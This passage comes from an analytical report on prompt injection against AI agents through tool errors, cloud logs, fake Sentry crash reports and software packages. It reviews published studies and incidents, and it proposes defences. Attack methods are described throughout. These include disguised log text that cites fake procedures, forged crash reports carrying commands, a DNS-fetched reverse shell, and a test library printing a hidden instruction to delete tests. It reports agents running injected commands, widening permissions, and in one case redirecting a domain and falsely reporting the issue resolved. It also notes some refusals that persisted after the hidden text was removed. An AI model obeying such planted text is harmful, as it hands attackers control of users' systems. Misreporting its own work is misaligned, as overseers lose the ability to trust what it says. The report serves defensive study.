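*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues instead that planted instructions work because a model infers who wrote a piece of text mainly from how it sounds, even though the software labels each part of the conversation.

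To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the labels from a model's internal activity. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so it couldn't learn to rely on the wording. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output and gave them to four open models. The classifier rated the text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's. The models' internal representations apparently reflected the style of the text much more than its label.

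This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send a private file to an attacker, varying the text around the same command. The attacks worked 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most.

This explanation suggests that a false error works when it seems to come from someone the model ought to obey, such as an administrator enforcing a policy. Several of the variations Patel and Pai tried change how authoritative the error sounds. But applying the explanation to errors is a conjecture, because Ye and colleagues didn't test error messages, and the models whose internal activity they examined were fairly small.

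The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model responds to tone, an authoritative instruction should work about as well in a successful result as in an error, and developers would gain little from treating errors as a separate problem. If the model responds to the failure itself, the same instruction should work better in an error, even with identical wording.

### Why Gemini CLI and Codex refused

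When Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex refused to obey planted errors, Patel and Pai attributed this to protections in the software around the models and gave a different explanation for each agent.

Gemini CLI flagged the message as an attempt to steal data, then used its own text search to complete the user's task. The built-in search may have helped, because the agent didn't need the faulty tool. A code-executing agent can often write its own replacement for a broken tool. But the agent in the door experiment could reach the database only through the attacker's server, so it had fewer alternatives.

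Patel and Pai attribute the Codex result to constraints in AGENTS.md, a file of developers' instructions for coding agents. The result is therefore harder to generalise, because another project's file may not contain such constraints. The log of the Codex test also refers to project instructions that required the agent to use the search tool, so the test didn't show how Codex behaves in a project without instructions.

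They warn that custom-built agents may lack these protections, and that developers would have to add some, for example by screening errors before the model reads them. The setup in the main experiment, which used a neutral system prompt, is probably closer to such an agent than to Codex.

Codex does follow some planted instructions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) describes tests of Codex running GPT-5.5 with the attacker's text in the project's own files. When the user made ordinary requests, the attacks succeeded in 25% of runs with the text in a configuration file and 45% with it in a test file. Codex alerted the user in only 2.5% of the test-file runs. These instructions didn't arrive in errors, so the results don't contradict the earlier refusal, but they are a reason not to treat it as evidence of a general defence.

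Small wording changes can also overcome a product's resistance. *CARI* (2026) tested planted runtime feedback on Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. With the original text, both agents resisted every attempt to make them change file permissions. When the researchers reworded the text and changed nothing else, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of runs on Codex and 40% on Claude Code. The percentages suggest only about fifteen runs each, but a rise from zero to nearly half is unlikely to be luck. Patel and Pai may therefore have shown only that two products rejected particular messages, not that they would reject planted errors in general.

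### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Patel and Pai's comparison on later models. The closest evidence concerns planted text in general. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a test that replayed 43 attacks on five newer models, using hidden instructions that people had actually placed on GitHub. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, complied fully or partly with eight (19%).

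That model was the smallest and fastest of the five, and developers often choose small, fast models for agents that run automatically on every new bug report. Some refusals also stopped the legitimate task and persisted even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. The researchers tested attacks that people had already used in public, and the results from *CARI* suggest that an attacker who can reword a failed message would do better.

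## Attacker text in cloud logs read by debugging agents

In the door experiment and in Patel and Pai's tests, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools. To plant text in a log, an attacker often needs only to use the application and cause an error. Companies have begun using agents to read these logs and diagnose failures, and some of these agents can also change the systems they investigate.

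Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs. Seven sometimes ran the attacker's command exactly as it appeared in the log, and one did so in 86% of trials.

### How a user's input becomes advice

Suppose someone on a social network tries to follow a user who doesn't exist. The application logs an error that quotes the name the person typed, because an engineer may need it to trace the fault. If the person typed a sentence instead of a name, the log contains that sentence. When an agent later reads the log, the sentence may look like an explanation of the fault and a way to fix it.

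The example comes from *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, which first appeared in August 2025. Shah overlooks this paper when calling cloud logs a previously unevaluated route for injection. Pasquini and colleagues wrote a program that explores a website, puts the attacker's text into every field it can change, and requests pages that don't exist. On a test copy of a social network, 120 of these requests produced 29 records containing the text.

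An attacker may be able to start the agent's investigation with the same requests that plant text in the logs. In most of the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, more than 100 failed requests in a minute set off an alert, and the alert started the investigation.

The attacker needs no password or permissions in the victim's cloud account, because the agent acts with its own permissions. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

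### What Shah tested

LogJack consists of 42 texts that Shah placed in real resources on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most are in application logs, and the others are in error reports, the output of automated software builds, and records of account activity. Thirty-two of the texts contain an attack, and the other ten are harmless controls, which describe ordinary errors or incidents that someone has already fixed.

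Some attacks are meant to widen permissions, and others to steal data, alter settings or create new resources. Six are meant to achieve remote code execution, in which a machine runs code of the attacker's choice. Shah wrote the attacks in three styles. Obvious ones state that they are overriding the agent's instructions, disguised ones resemble normal operational advice, and obfuscated ones split a command across lines or bury it in structured data. One disguised attack reports a permission error and cites a made-up company procedure that calls for the reader to give a production service much broader permissions.

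The agent had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command without running it, and ended the trial at the first command it classed as dangerous. Shah tried each text five times on each model with each of three system prompts:

- The active prompt told the agent that it could investigate problems and fix them.
- The passive prompt added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
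- The encouraged prompt told it to carry out a fix as soon as it identified one.

This gave 160 attack trials for each combination of model and prompt. Shah's main measure was how often the first dangerous command exactly matched the injected command.

Shah put the texts straight into the logs, so the experiment tests only what happens once an agent reads them. The claim that an attacker needs no cloud permissions is most convincing for application logs. An attacker who wanted to influence a software build's output, for instance, would usually have to contribute code or control a package the build uses. Shah's disguised attacks also read as if the application had written the advice, whereas text typed into a web form would more often appear in the middle of a log message about a missing user.

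Pasquini and colleagues tested the whole route, including this awkward placement, which did little to protect the agents. In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the attacker's fix about 90% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application that logged only the addresses of requested pages, which garbled the planted text. They counted a trial as a success when another model judged that the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's. That criterion is easier to meet than Shah's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

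### How often models ran the injected command

The table gives Shah's results. The intervals show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result. All figures are for the active prompt except those in the fourth column.

| Model | Ran the injected command word for word | 95% interval | Same measure, passive prompt | Remote code execution attempts, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 30.0% | 29 |
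| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 1.9% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 0.6% | 8 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 0% | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0–2.3% | 0% | 0 |

The differences between models are convincingly large, but the intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the 160 trials per model as independent, although these were 32 texts tried five times each, and a model that follows a text's instructions once will often do so again. If all five trials of a text always agreed, Shah would effectively have only 32 results per model, and the upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be about 11% instead of 2.3%.

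Sonnet's zero is also less certain because Shah's software ended 31 trials when Sonnet issued a dangerous command of its own. Sonnet might have run the injected command if those trials had continued.

The passive prompt, a single sentence from the developer, removed nearly all the risk that Shah measured in every model but Llama, which still ran the injected command in 30% of trials. The prompt tells the agent not to fix anything, so a company that wants automatic repairs can't use it. It also leaves the agent's tools in place and relies on the model to comply. Removing the tools that make changes would protect even an agent running on Llama.

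The last column counts attempts at remote code execution, because Shah's software never ran the commands. Neither Claude model made an attempt with any of the three prompts. The encouraged prompt increased the number of attempts for five of the other six models but reduced Llama's from 29 to 19. Shah doesn't explain the drop.

Newer models have superseded the ones in the table, and GPT-4o was already nearly two years old when Shah tested it. The individual rates are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would see today.

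### Why disguised attacks worked better

GPT-4o resisted one of the obvious attacks in all five trials, but it ran the command in all five when a disguised attack cited a fake procedure for changing permissions. Devstral also ran a command that widened a role's permissions in all five trials, explaining that "the resolution is documented in the logs". Both attacks were attempts at authorisation corruption, and they succeeded by looking like routine maintenance. Patel and Pai's attacks were designed only to obtain data, whereas here at least two models obeyed an error containing instructions to change permissions.

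Agents showed the same preference for plausible text in other experiments with logs. Pasquini and colleagues replaced their false diagnoses with ten standard injection phrases from public sources, and none of these worked. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. An agent can act on a false diagnosis without abandoning its task, because doing so looks like a quick way to complete it.

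Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a small model, GPT-4o mini, that sorted security logs into harmless and malicious entries. The model had no tools, so the worst it could do was mislead an analyst. Text telling the model to ignore its instructions and call an attack harmless never worked, but text that claimed to come from a security administrator worked on 68% of malicious entries. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that a model judges who wrote a text largely from how the text sounds.

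Telling the model that log fields were untrusted and putting labelled tags around them reduced the 68% to 15%. Summaries were harder to protect. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict distorted 96% of summaries with no defence and 38% with the strongest one. Most distorted summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the entry harmless, so a check for false verdicts alone would have missed them.

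Agents can also make a false diagnosis more believable. Pasquini and colleagues found that their agents often looked up system details, such as the exact web server version, and added them to the attacker's explanation. These accurate details, which an outsider would be unlikely to know, might make an engineer reviewing the proposed fix trust it more.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Shah also recorded how often each model detected the attack and how often it issued any dangerous command, whether or not the command came from the log. These figures are for the active prompt.

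| Model | Detected the attack | Any dangerous command, attack trials | Any dangerous command, control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.3% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 8.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 10.0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 19.4% | 0% |

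Sonnet detected 71.9% of the attacks but issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. Shah concludes that detecting attacks and resisting them are separate abilities, and that an agent with a high detection rate can still act on an attack.

The conclusion is probably right, but these totals don't prove it. Sonnet detected the attack in 115 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. These add up to 146, fewer than the 160 trials, so Sonnet may never have done both in the same trial. The same is true of Opus, with 128 and 25. To settle this, Shah would have to report how often a model issued a dangerous command after detecting the attack.

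A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. Gemini identified the injected text as suspicious and removed a web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". Gemini evidently treated the attack as a good fix with a bad part in it, even though the whole command came from someone with no authority to propose fixes. Shah's main measure would miss this failure because the edited command no longer matched the injected one.

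In 45 trials, Sonnet didn't detect the attack but still didn't run the injected command, possibly because it was investigating the fault in its own way. A developer who judged models by how often they reported attacks would undervalue this resistance.

Opus issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of control trials, so the 15.6% can't be attributed to the attacks. It seems to issue such commands occasionally whatever the log contains. The attacks do account for the 8.8% of trials in which it copied the injected command, since that command came from the planted text.

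The controls point the other way for Sonnet, which issued no dangerous commands in 50 control trials. The attacks may have led it to make riskier repairs even when it didn't copy them. But there were only ten control texts, and Sonnet's 31 dangerous trials could have come from as few as seven of the 32 attacks. In that case, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap between attacks and controls is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

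Llama's 44% on the controls suggests that an agent could damage a system even without an attacker. Some of the controls describe repairs that someone has already completed, and Shah included them to see whether models would carry out the old commands again.

All these figures depend on how Shah's software classified commands as dangerous. It compared each command with a list of patterns, such as changes to permissions or deletion of data, and Shah did not validate the list. This method can flag a sensible repair or miss a harmful command. Some of Opus's flagged commands on the controls may have been reasonable attempts to fix a real error.

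### Why commercial filters missed the attacks

Shah ran the same texts through filters that companies sell or publish to catch prompt injections. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks, an obvious one. Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier flagged one attack and one harmless control. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results, so it could not flag any of the attacks.

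Shah reports that the filters detected the same attacks when they were not formatted as logs, and argues that timestamps, service names and error codes make the planted text look like ordinary operations. Length may also have contributed, since a few hostile sentences could be harder to spot in a page of routine entries. Testing the same attacks in ordinary prose as long as the logs would separate the two explanations.

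When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that such bypasses were outside its reward programme, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

Pasquini and colleagues also got their false diagnoses past Prompt Shields and two other filters, one from Meta and one academic, so the weakness doesn't depend on Shah's choice of texts. An attacker can make detection even harder by spreading an instruction over several log entries, none of which looks suspicious alone. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that this worked 76.4% of the time. Combining filters with stricter prompts and checks on the model's output cut that rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

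Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't have to recognise hostile text. Before the agent is deployed, the developer sends a harmless marker word through every input of the application and finds where it appears in the logs. From then on, software replaces any user input in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the entry. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks against this defence, none succeeded, and they report that the agents could still diagnose faults almost as well.

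For application logs, this looks more promising than filtering, but it protects only the places the developer found. It would not have helped in the door experiment, where the attacker wrote the whole error. Labels may also hide useful information when an agent is debugging a program rather than a running service. If the agent with the sales file had received a label instead of "twelve", it would have known that a cell was not a number, but not that it contained a number written in words.

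### Attacks on working products

Shah tested models in a purpose-built agent that could run any command, and acknowledges that deployed agents may have narrower powers. An earlier case shows that attacker text in logs can influence a commercial product. The security company Tenable (2025) put instructions in a part of a web request that normally identifies the visitor's browser. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist followed them when a user asked it to summarise the resulting log entry. The interface hid the full entry unless the user clicked for more details. SecurityWeek reported that Google has since patched the flaw.

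In August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks on agents that could also make changes. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one in which Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocked a request but recorded it word for word, including the attacker's instructions. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the blocked request, the agent redirected the company's domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. In another attack, Tenet planted a fake alert using the kind of Datadog key that companies often leave exposed on their websites, and the agent ran a command that stole cloud credentials. Tenet also attacked agents through the error-tracking service Sentry.

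Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked in nine of ten attempts. That rate needs independent confirmation, because the sample is small and Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack. Even one success would show that a log entry can make a real product change settings it has permission to change. Tenet also used one agent to write an attack on another. The attacking agent used each refusal to learn what wording the target would accept, and revised its text until the target obeyed. Shah's fixed set of texts doesn't test attacks that adapt in this way.

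According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026), Tenet's advice includes blocking outbound network access by default and having a person approve every command. Shah also recommends requiring approval for changes, as well as checking each proposed command and limiting tools to what the job requires.

Cloud companies are giving their debugging agents more power. AWS advised customers to give its DevOps Agent only the read permissions it needed for investigations. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that the agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. A poisoned log could already mislead an engineer who read the agent's findings. Now the agent could carry out the attacker's fix itself, if the customer has granted it the necessary permissions.

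## Fake crash reports sent through Sentry

Two months before demonstrating its attacks on cloud logs, Tenet used a fake crash report to take over coding agents. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, calls the attack "agentjacking". Tenet sent the report through Sentry, a service that collects errors from other companies' software. When a developer asked an agent to fix the errors listed there, the agent ran Tenet's chosen program on the developer's computer.

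### How a stranger's report came to look like Sentry's advice

When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page can send Sentry a description of what went wrong. The page includes a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies which project the report belongs to. Anyone can find the key in the page's source code. Sentry designed the key to be public because it lets people submit reports but not read existing ones.

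Sentry couldn't easily keep the key secret, because the browser needs it to send a report and visitors can read whatever their browsers receive. Sentry therefore can't use the key to tell a real crash from one that somebody made up.

Agents read these reports through Sentry's MCP server, which returns them in markdown, a simple notation for headings and blocks of code. Tenet wrote its fake report in markdown too, and put a command under the heading "Resolution". According to The Hacker News, the report looked identical to Sentry's own template. Nothing showed the model which text came from Sentry and which came from an outsider.

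The developer then only had to make an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetched the report, mistook the command for a diagnostic step and ran it. The command downloaded a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and the package ran with the developer's privileges. Tenet's package checked what it could access, but an attacker's package could have stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

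Nobody tampered with the MCP server, unlike in the door experiment. Sentry's server can only fetch reports, and the agent ran the command with a separate tool, its command line. A developer who reviewed the two tools separately might reasonably have approved both.

Tenet emphasises that every step in the chain is authorised. The software did permit each step, but the developer had asked for a bug fix and had not agreed to run a stranger's package. The attacker does not need to change any permissions, because the developer's account can already do everything the attack requires. Authorisation corruption could come later, if the attacker used a stolen key to create accounts or widen access.

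### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a fake report, but this is a poor estimate of how many are vulnerable. An attack also requires someone at the organisation to have connected an agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands, which not all of them will have done. A longer search would presumably have found more keys, though, because any website that uses Sentry in the browser publishes one.

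Tenet also reports that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. One of the agents belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion, according to TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg. These results show that the attack can work outside a laboratory, but they don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of failures.

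Tenet reports a success rate of 85%, but published accounts differ on which tests and agents that figure covers. The Hacker News links it to tests against more than 100 organisations. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as the agents that Tenet hijacked. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it as the rate against Claude Code alone and lists the 100 agents separately. (Callahan's byline on the news site Forkast may belong to an AI writer, so this account deserves less weight.) None of the three gives the number of attempts or the model versions.

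The 85% would be hard to measure at companies that weren't cooperating. The package could report back to Tenet when an agent ran it, but Tenet would normally hear nothing if an agent read the fake error and refused, or if no agent ever opened the report. To calculate a percentage, Tenet would have needed to know how many agents refused. The figure therefore seems more likely to come from sessions Tenet could watch, either in its own laboratory or at companies helping with the test.

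If so, the 85% is the chance that an agent obeys the fake report after reading it. The chance of success against a company chosen at random would be lower, because a developer there would have to use an agent with Sentry, and the agent would have to open the fake report instead of a real one.

The missing details also make it hard to compare the 85% with Codex's refusals in Patel and Pai's tests, or with the lower rates in *CARI*. Tenet's rate may be higher because it disguised the attack better or tested weaker models, and approval settings might matter as well. Tenet says the attack requires no user interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow, but for some developers that workflow includes approving each command. An agent that runs commands without approval is much easier to hijack than one whose user has to approve an unfamiliar package.

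In June, Tech Jacks Solutions described the 85% and the 2,388 as Tenet's own figures, which nobody had independently reproduced. Agents also accepted false repair advice in experiments by Shah and by Pasquini and colleagues, which makes the mechanism easy to believe. But those experiments used different agents and text, so they can't confirm Tenet's rate.

Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to present the attack as common and hard to stop. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its public launch on 17 June, eight days after the post. By March, a Tenet Security sales sheet was already using "agentjacking" to describe instructions planted in emails and customer records. The June post concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", which favours Tenet's business.

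### Whether the companies had agreed

Tenet describes its tests as controlled. This could mean that the companies had agreed to take part, or only that Tenet's package did no damage. The Hacker News, The Next Web and TechSpective repeat the description without explaining how Tenet obtained consent, if it did.

The difference matters ethically and probably legally. If Tenet sent fake errors to companies that knew nothing about the tests, it caused their employees' computers to run its code without permission. A harmless package would make this less serious, but the companies would still not have agreed to let Tenet's software inspect their developers' machines.

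Whether the companies consented also affects how far the results apply to others. A company that had agreed to a test might have set up an agent for it and asked the agent to look at the new error straight away. If the companies didn't know about the test, the 100 successes would be better evidence of ordinary working habits, because each would mean that a developer had sent an agent to Sentry for their own reasons.

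### Why warnings didn't stop the agents

Tenet tried to prevent this by telling the agents to distrust what their tools returned. It put the warnings in system prompts and in skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. The agents ran the code anyway, and Callahan reports that Tenet concluded a better prompt cannot fix the problem.

Sternberg told TechSpective he thinks the failure occurs because the agent sees what looks like a real problem, reasons its way to a fix, and treats the fix as the result of its own investigation. It doesn't recognise that the fix came from outside, so it doesn't apply a warning about outside data.

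This explanation fits the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, in which agents added their own details to the attacker's diagnosis. By the time such an agent decides to act, the idea may look to it like its own work. But Sternberg is inferring what happened inside the model from what the agent did. Researchers could test his explanation by making the agent state where each command came from before running it. If he is right, agents should often credit the attacker's command to their own analysis, and those agents should be the ones that ignore the warning.

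Tenet's result also doesn't show that warnings are useless. The published accounts don't compare success rates with and without a warning. If a warning had cut the rate from 85% to 40%, it would still be true that "the agents ran the code anyway". Stricter prompts helped substantially in tests by Pandey and Bhujang and in tests by Shah.

Shah's ban on repairs was easier to follow than Tenet's warning, because the agent only had to notice that it was about to make a change. Tenet's warning required the agent to remember which of its ideas had come from a tool while making a repair the user had asked for.

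### Sentry's response

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to Tenet, as relayed by Callahan (2026) in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's fake reports. Callahan dates the filter to 12 June at the latest.

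Those three words are not much evidence of Sentry's position, particularly since they come from the company criticising it. They probably mean that a service which accepts reports from anyone can't reliably tell genuine text from hostile text. That seems right, because real error messages can contain almost anything, including commands and instructions for fixing a fault, so a strict filter would discard reports that developers need. A narrow filter like Sentry's stops copies of Tenet's attack, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the attack.

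### Who should fix it

The argument about what Sentry can defend against is weaker for its MCP server. The service that receives reports can't verify who wrote them, but the server that passes them to agents could distinguish submitted text from text added by Sentry. It could display the submitted text without formatting, or put it in a separate field marked as external. The MCP specification already requires servers to sanitise what their tools return.

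Such a change would remove the imitation of Sentry's template, but a plain sentence recommending a command would still reach the model, and some models would probably follow it. Neutral labels like those of Pasquini and colleagues would remove that sentence too, but they would often also remove the message that the developer needs.

In an automated audit on 13 March, the security company Snyk (2026) warned that a skill for using Sentry fetched text written by outsiders and used it to determine what to do next. Snyk rated the risk as medium. Three months later, Tenet showed how far an attacker could exploit it.

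Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, reports that Sentry left the root fix to model vendors and agent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that Sentry recommended middleware, software that would sit between the error reports and the agent.

There is a good case for the makers of agents doing more, since their software runs the harmful command. Fixing Sentry alone would also leave agents exposed to attacks through support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation, as The Next Web points out. Sternberg responds that a company like Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. He may be right about packages, but an agent could follow a simpler rule and ask the user before running any command that first appeared in text fetched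 by a tool. The agent would need to record where each command came from, but it wouldn't need to know anything about the customer's business.

OpenAI's response to a different attack suggests how an agent's maker might argue against taking responsibility. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library that planted instructions for Codex. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added little to the existing danger of using a compromised library. This was reasonable because the attacker's code was already running on the victim's system. The same argument wouldn't apply to the Sentry attack, where the attacker starts with a public key and can't run any code until the agent runs it for them.

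Companies that use agents can also limit the damage without waiting for either side. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking network access to arbitrary sites, preventing agents from writing outside their working folder, and preventing them from accessing secrets. NVIDIA's security testers warn against relying too heavily on manual approval, because people who get constant requests start to approve them without reading.

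Tenet's own remedy, agent-jackstop, is of this kind. It is a free set of security settings for Claude Code and Cursor. The main setting blocks all network connections except those on an approved list, which should stop the agent from downloading the attacker's package or sending out stolen data. Other settings require approval for commands and block access to folders where developers keep credentials. Blocking unknown network addresses is an old defence, and by Tenet's account it works here, which is hard to reconcile with the claim at the end of the post's title that "nothing catches it".

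The settings work less well for JavaScript developers, who usually need npm. If they put the npm registry on the approved list, the agent can download the malicious package. The settings might still stop the package from sending anything to the attacker, but it could delete or alter files on the developer's machine. The settings also don't protect Codex, which Tenet says it hijacked too.

Sternberg compares the dispute to early cloud computing, when the industry took years to settle which security tasks belonged to the cloud company and which to the customer. He accepts that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent after the data leaves Sentry's server, but doesn't think this excuses anyone. The comparison is only partly useful, because a cloud customer usually dealt with one provider, whereas a developer using an agent with Sentry depends on at least two companies that have no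 contract with each other covering the connection.

### The August attack through Sentry's own agent

In August, Tenet described another attack through Sentry, which suggests the problem is not limited to other companies' agents. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors and proposes fixes. SecurityWeek reports that Seer read a fake report, adopted the attacker's fix as its own and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer's output and ran the attacker's code.

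The text in the June attack only looked like Sentry's advice, whereas in August Sentry's software wrote the advice itself, using an idea supplied by a stranger. Marking the submitted text as untrusted would no longer be enough, because Seer rephrases what it uses in its recommendation and the mark could be lost. To protect the coding agent, Sentry would have to record which recommendations relied on outside text and include that record with them.

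This attack also goes through Seer, which Sentry can more clearly be expected to defend. Sentry may be unable to tell who sent a crash report, but it controls what Seer reads and may recommend. For example, it could prevent Seer from recommending any command that appears in a submitted report, though this would also block some good suggestions.

As of 9 August, Callahan reported no broader fix from Sentry than the June filter. The attack also had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws that security teams use to decide what to patch. A CVE entry normally identifies a flaw in a particular product, so it is a poor fit for this attack, which depends on how two products work together. Companies that rely on the catalogue for alerts would therefore not have received one about this attack.

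## Software packages that put instructions in their errors and test output

In the June attack through Sentry, Tenet had to forge a crash report. A software package's author doesn't need to, because the package produces its own errors and test output, and an agent that runs it will read them. In one 2026 case, security researchers built a package with a real error and a recommended fix that gave them control of the developer's computer. In another that year, the maintainer of a Java testing library made it print an instruction for AI agents to delete users' tests.

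### A setup command that let an attacker in

The first case comes from *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026), in which Hall and Engelbrecht investigated whether an attacker who controlled only a public GitHub repository could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it with Claude Code. They wrote it for 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, which pays outside researchers for flaws they find in AI systems.

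The repository looked like a tool for deploying software. Its setup notes listed two steps, installing the required packages and then initialising the tool. A developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the packages and tried to use the tool, which stopped with an error message stating that it had not been initialised and giving the command to run. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that fetched text from the internet and ran it as a command.

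The fetched command opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it with the developer's privileges. The developer saw two lines of output, one about initialising the platform and one confirming that the environment was ready.

The attacker kept the hostile text in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. DNS records can also hold free text, and programs look them up so often that one more lookup attracts little attention.

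Once connected, the attacker could read any cloud keys and GitHub tokens in the developer's environment. Hall and Engelbrecht add that the attacker could leave their own login key on the machine and come back later. That would be authorisation corruption, because a computer's list of accepted keys records who may use it.

### What a reviewer could have seen

The setup command contains little more than the package's name and a word for initialising it, so a developer who saw it in an approval prompt would learn almost nothing about what it does. To find out, they would have to open the package, follow it to the script, and notice that the script runs whatever text the DNS record contains. Even then, the text itself would not be in the repository. The attacker could keep the record harmless while people reviewed the project, then change it the next day without changing any files.

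The hostile command is not in the repository, but the script that fetches and runs it is. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. A legitimate installer has little reason to run a DNS record as a command, so a careful reviewer who reached the line that does this should reject the project even without knowing what the record contained. A scanner could look for the same pattern. Claude Code could also have read the script first, though by Hall and Engelbrecht's account it considered only the immediate command.

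They recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything they fetch. Showing the scripts would have helped here. Fetched text is harder to handle, because the attacker's server could return one thing when the agent checks and another when the script runs. To prevent this, the agent would have to run the exact copy it had shown.

Even if developers don't understand the command, they can also limit the damage by blocking connections to unknown addresses, as with the fake Sentry reports, because the reverse shell has to connect to the attacker's server.

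### How much the error contributed

The setup notes already listed initialising the tool as the first step. An agent that followed them in order would have run the harmful command without seeing the error. Hall and Engelbrecht didn't report trying the repository without the error, or with the error and no setup notes, so it's unclear how much the error mattered.

The attacker's code was also running before the error appeared, since the package itself raised the error. The package could have fetched and run the hostile text itself at that point, without any further help from the agent. OpenAI made a similar argument when it played down the malicious library that planted instructions for Codex. The error mainly helps the attacker hide the attack, because people expect a setup script to contact the internet. It might matter more with an agent that runs programs in a sandbox but runs setup commands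 outside it.

A human developer could easily have fallen for the same repository, but might have stopped to read the script. Someone who has asked an agent to get a project running has probably decided not to look at the details.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* accurately calls the attack a proof of concept. The 0DIN report mentions no victims. It names Claude Code but not the model, and gives neither a success rate nor a number of attempts. According to the report, nobody had to approve a suspicious command. The agent may have been running without approvals, or the developer may have approved commands that looked harmless. One success is enough to show that the attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would work.

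### The jqwik release

The second case involves jqwik, a Java library that people were already using for property-based testing. In this kind of testing, the programmer states a rule that the code should always obey, and the library generates many inputs, 1,000 by default, to look for one that breaks it. On 25 May 2026, jqwik's maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0 on Maven Central, a public registry of Java packages. Whenever it ran tests, the new version printed a one-line instruction to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code.

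Most people running the tests would never have seen this line, because the library then sent control characters that make a terminal erase it. Software that records output instead of displaying it keeps the erased text, so the instruction stayed in build logs and in the text that coding agents receive. It wasn't an error message, and the library printed it even when every test passed. But an agent trying to repair a failing build reads the whole test output, so it would read the instruction along with the failures.

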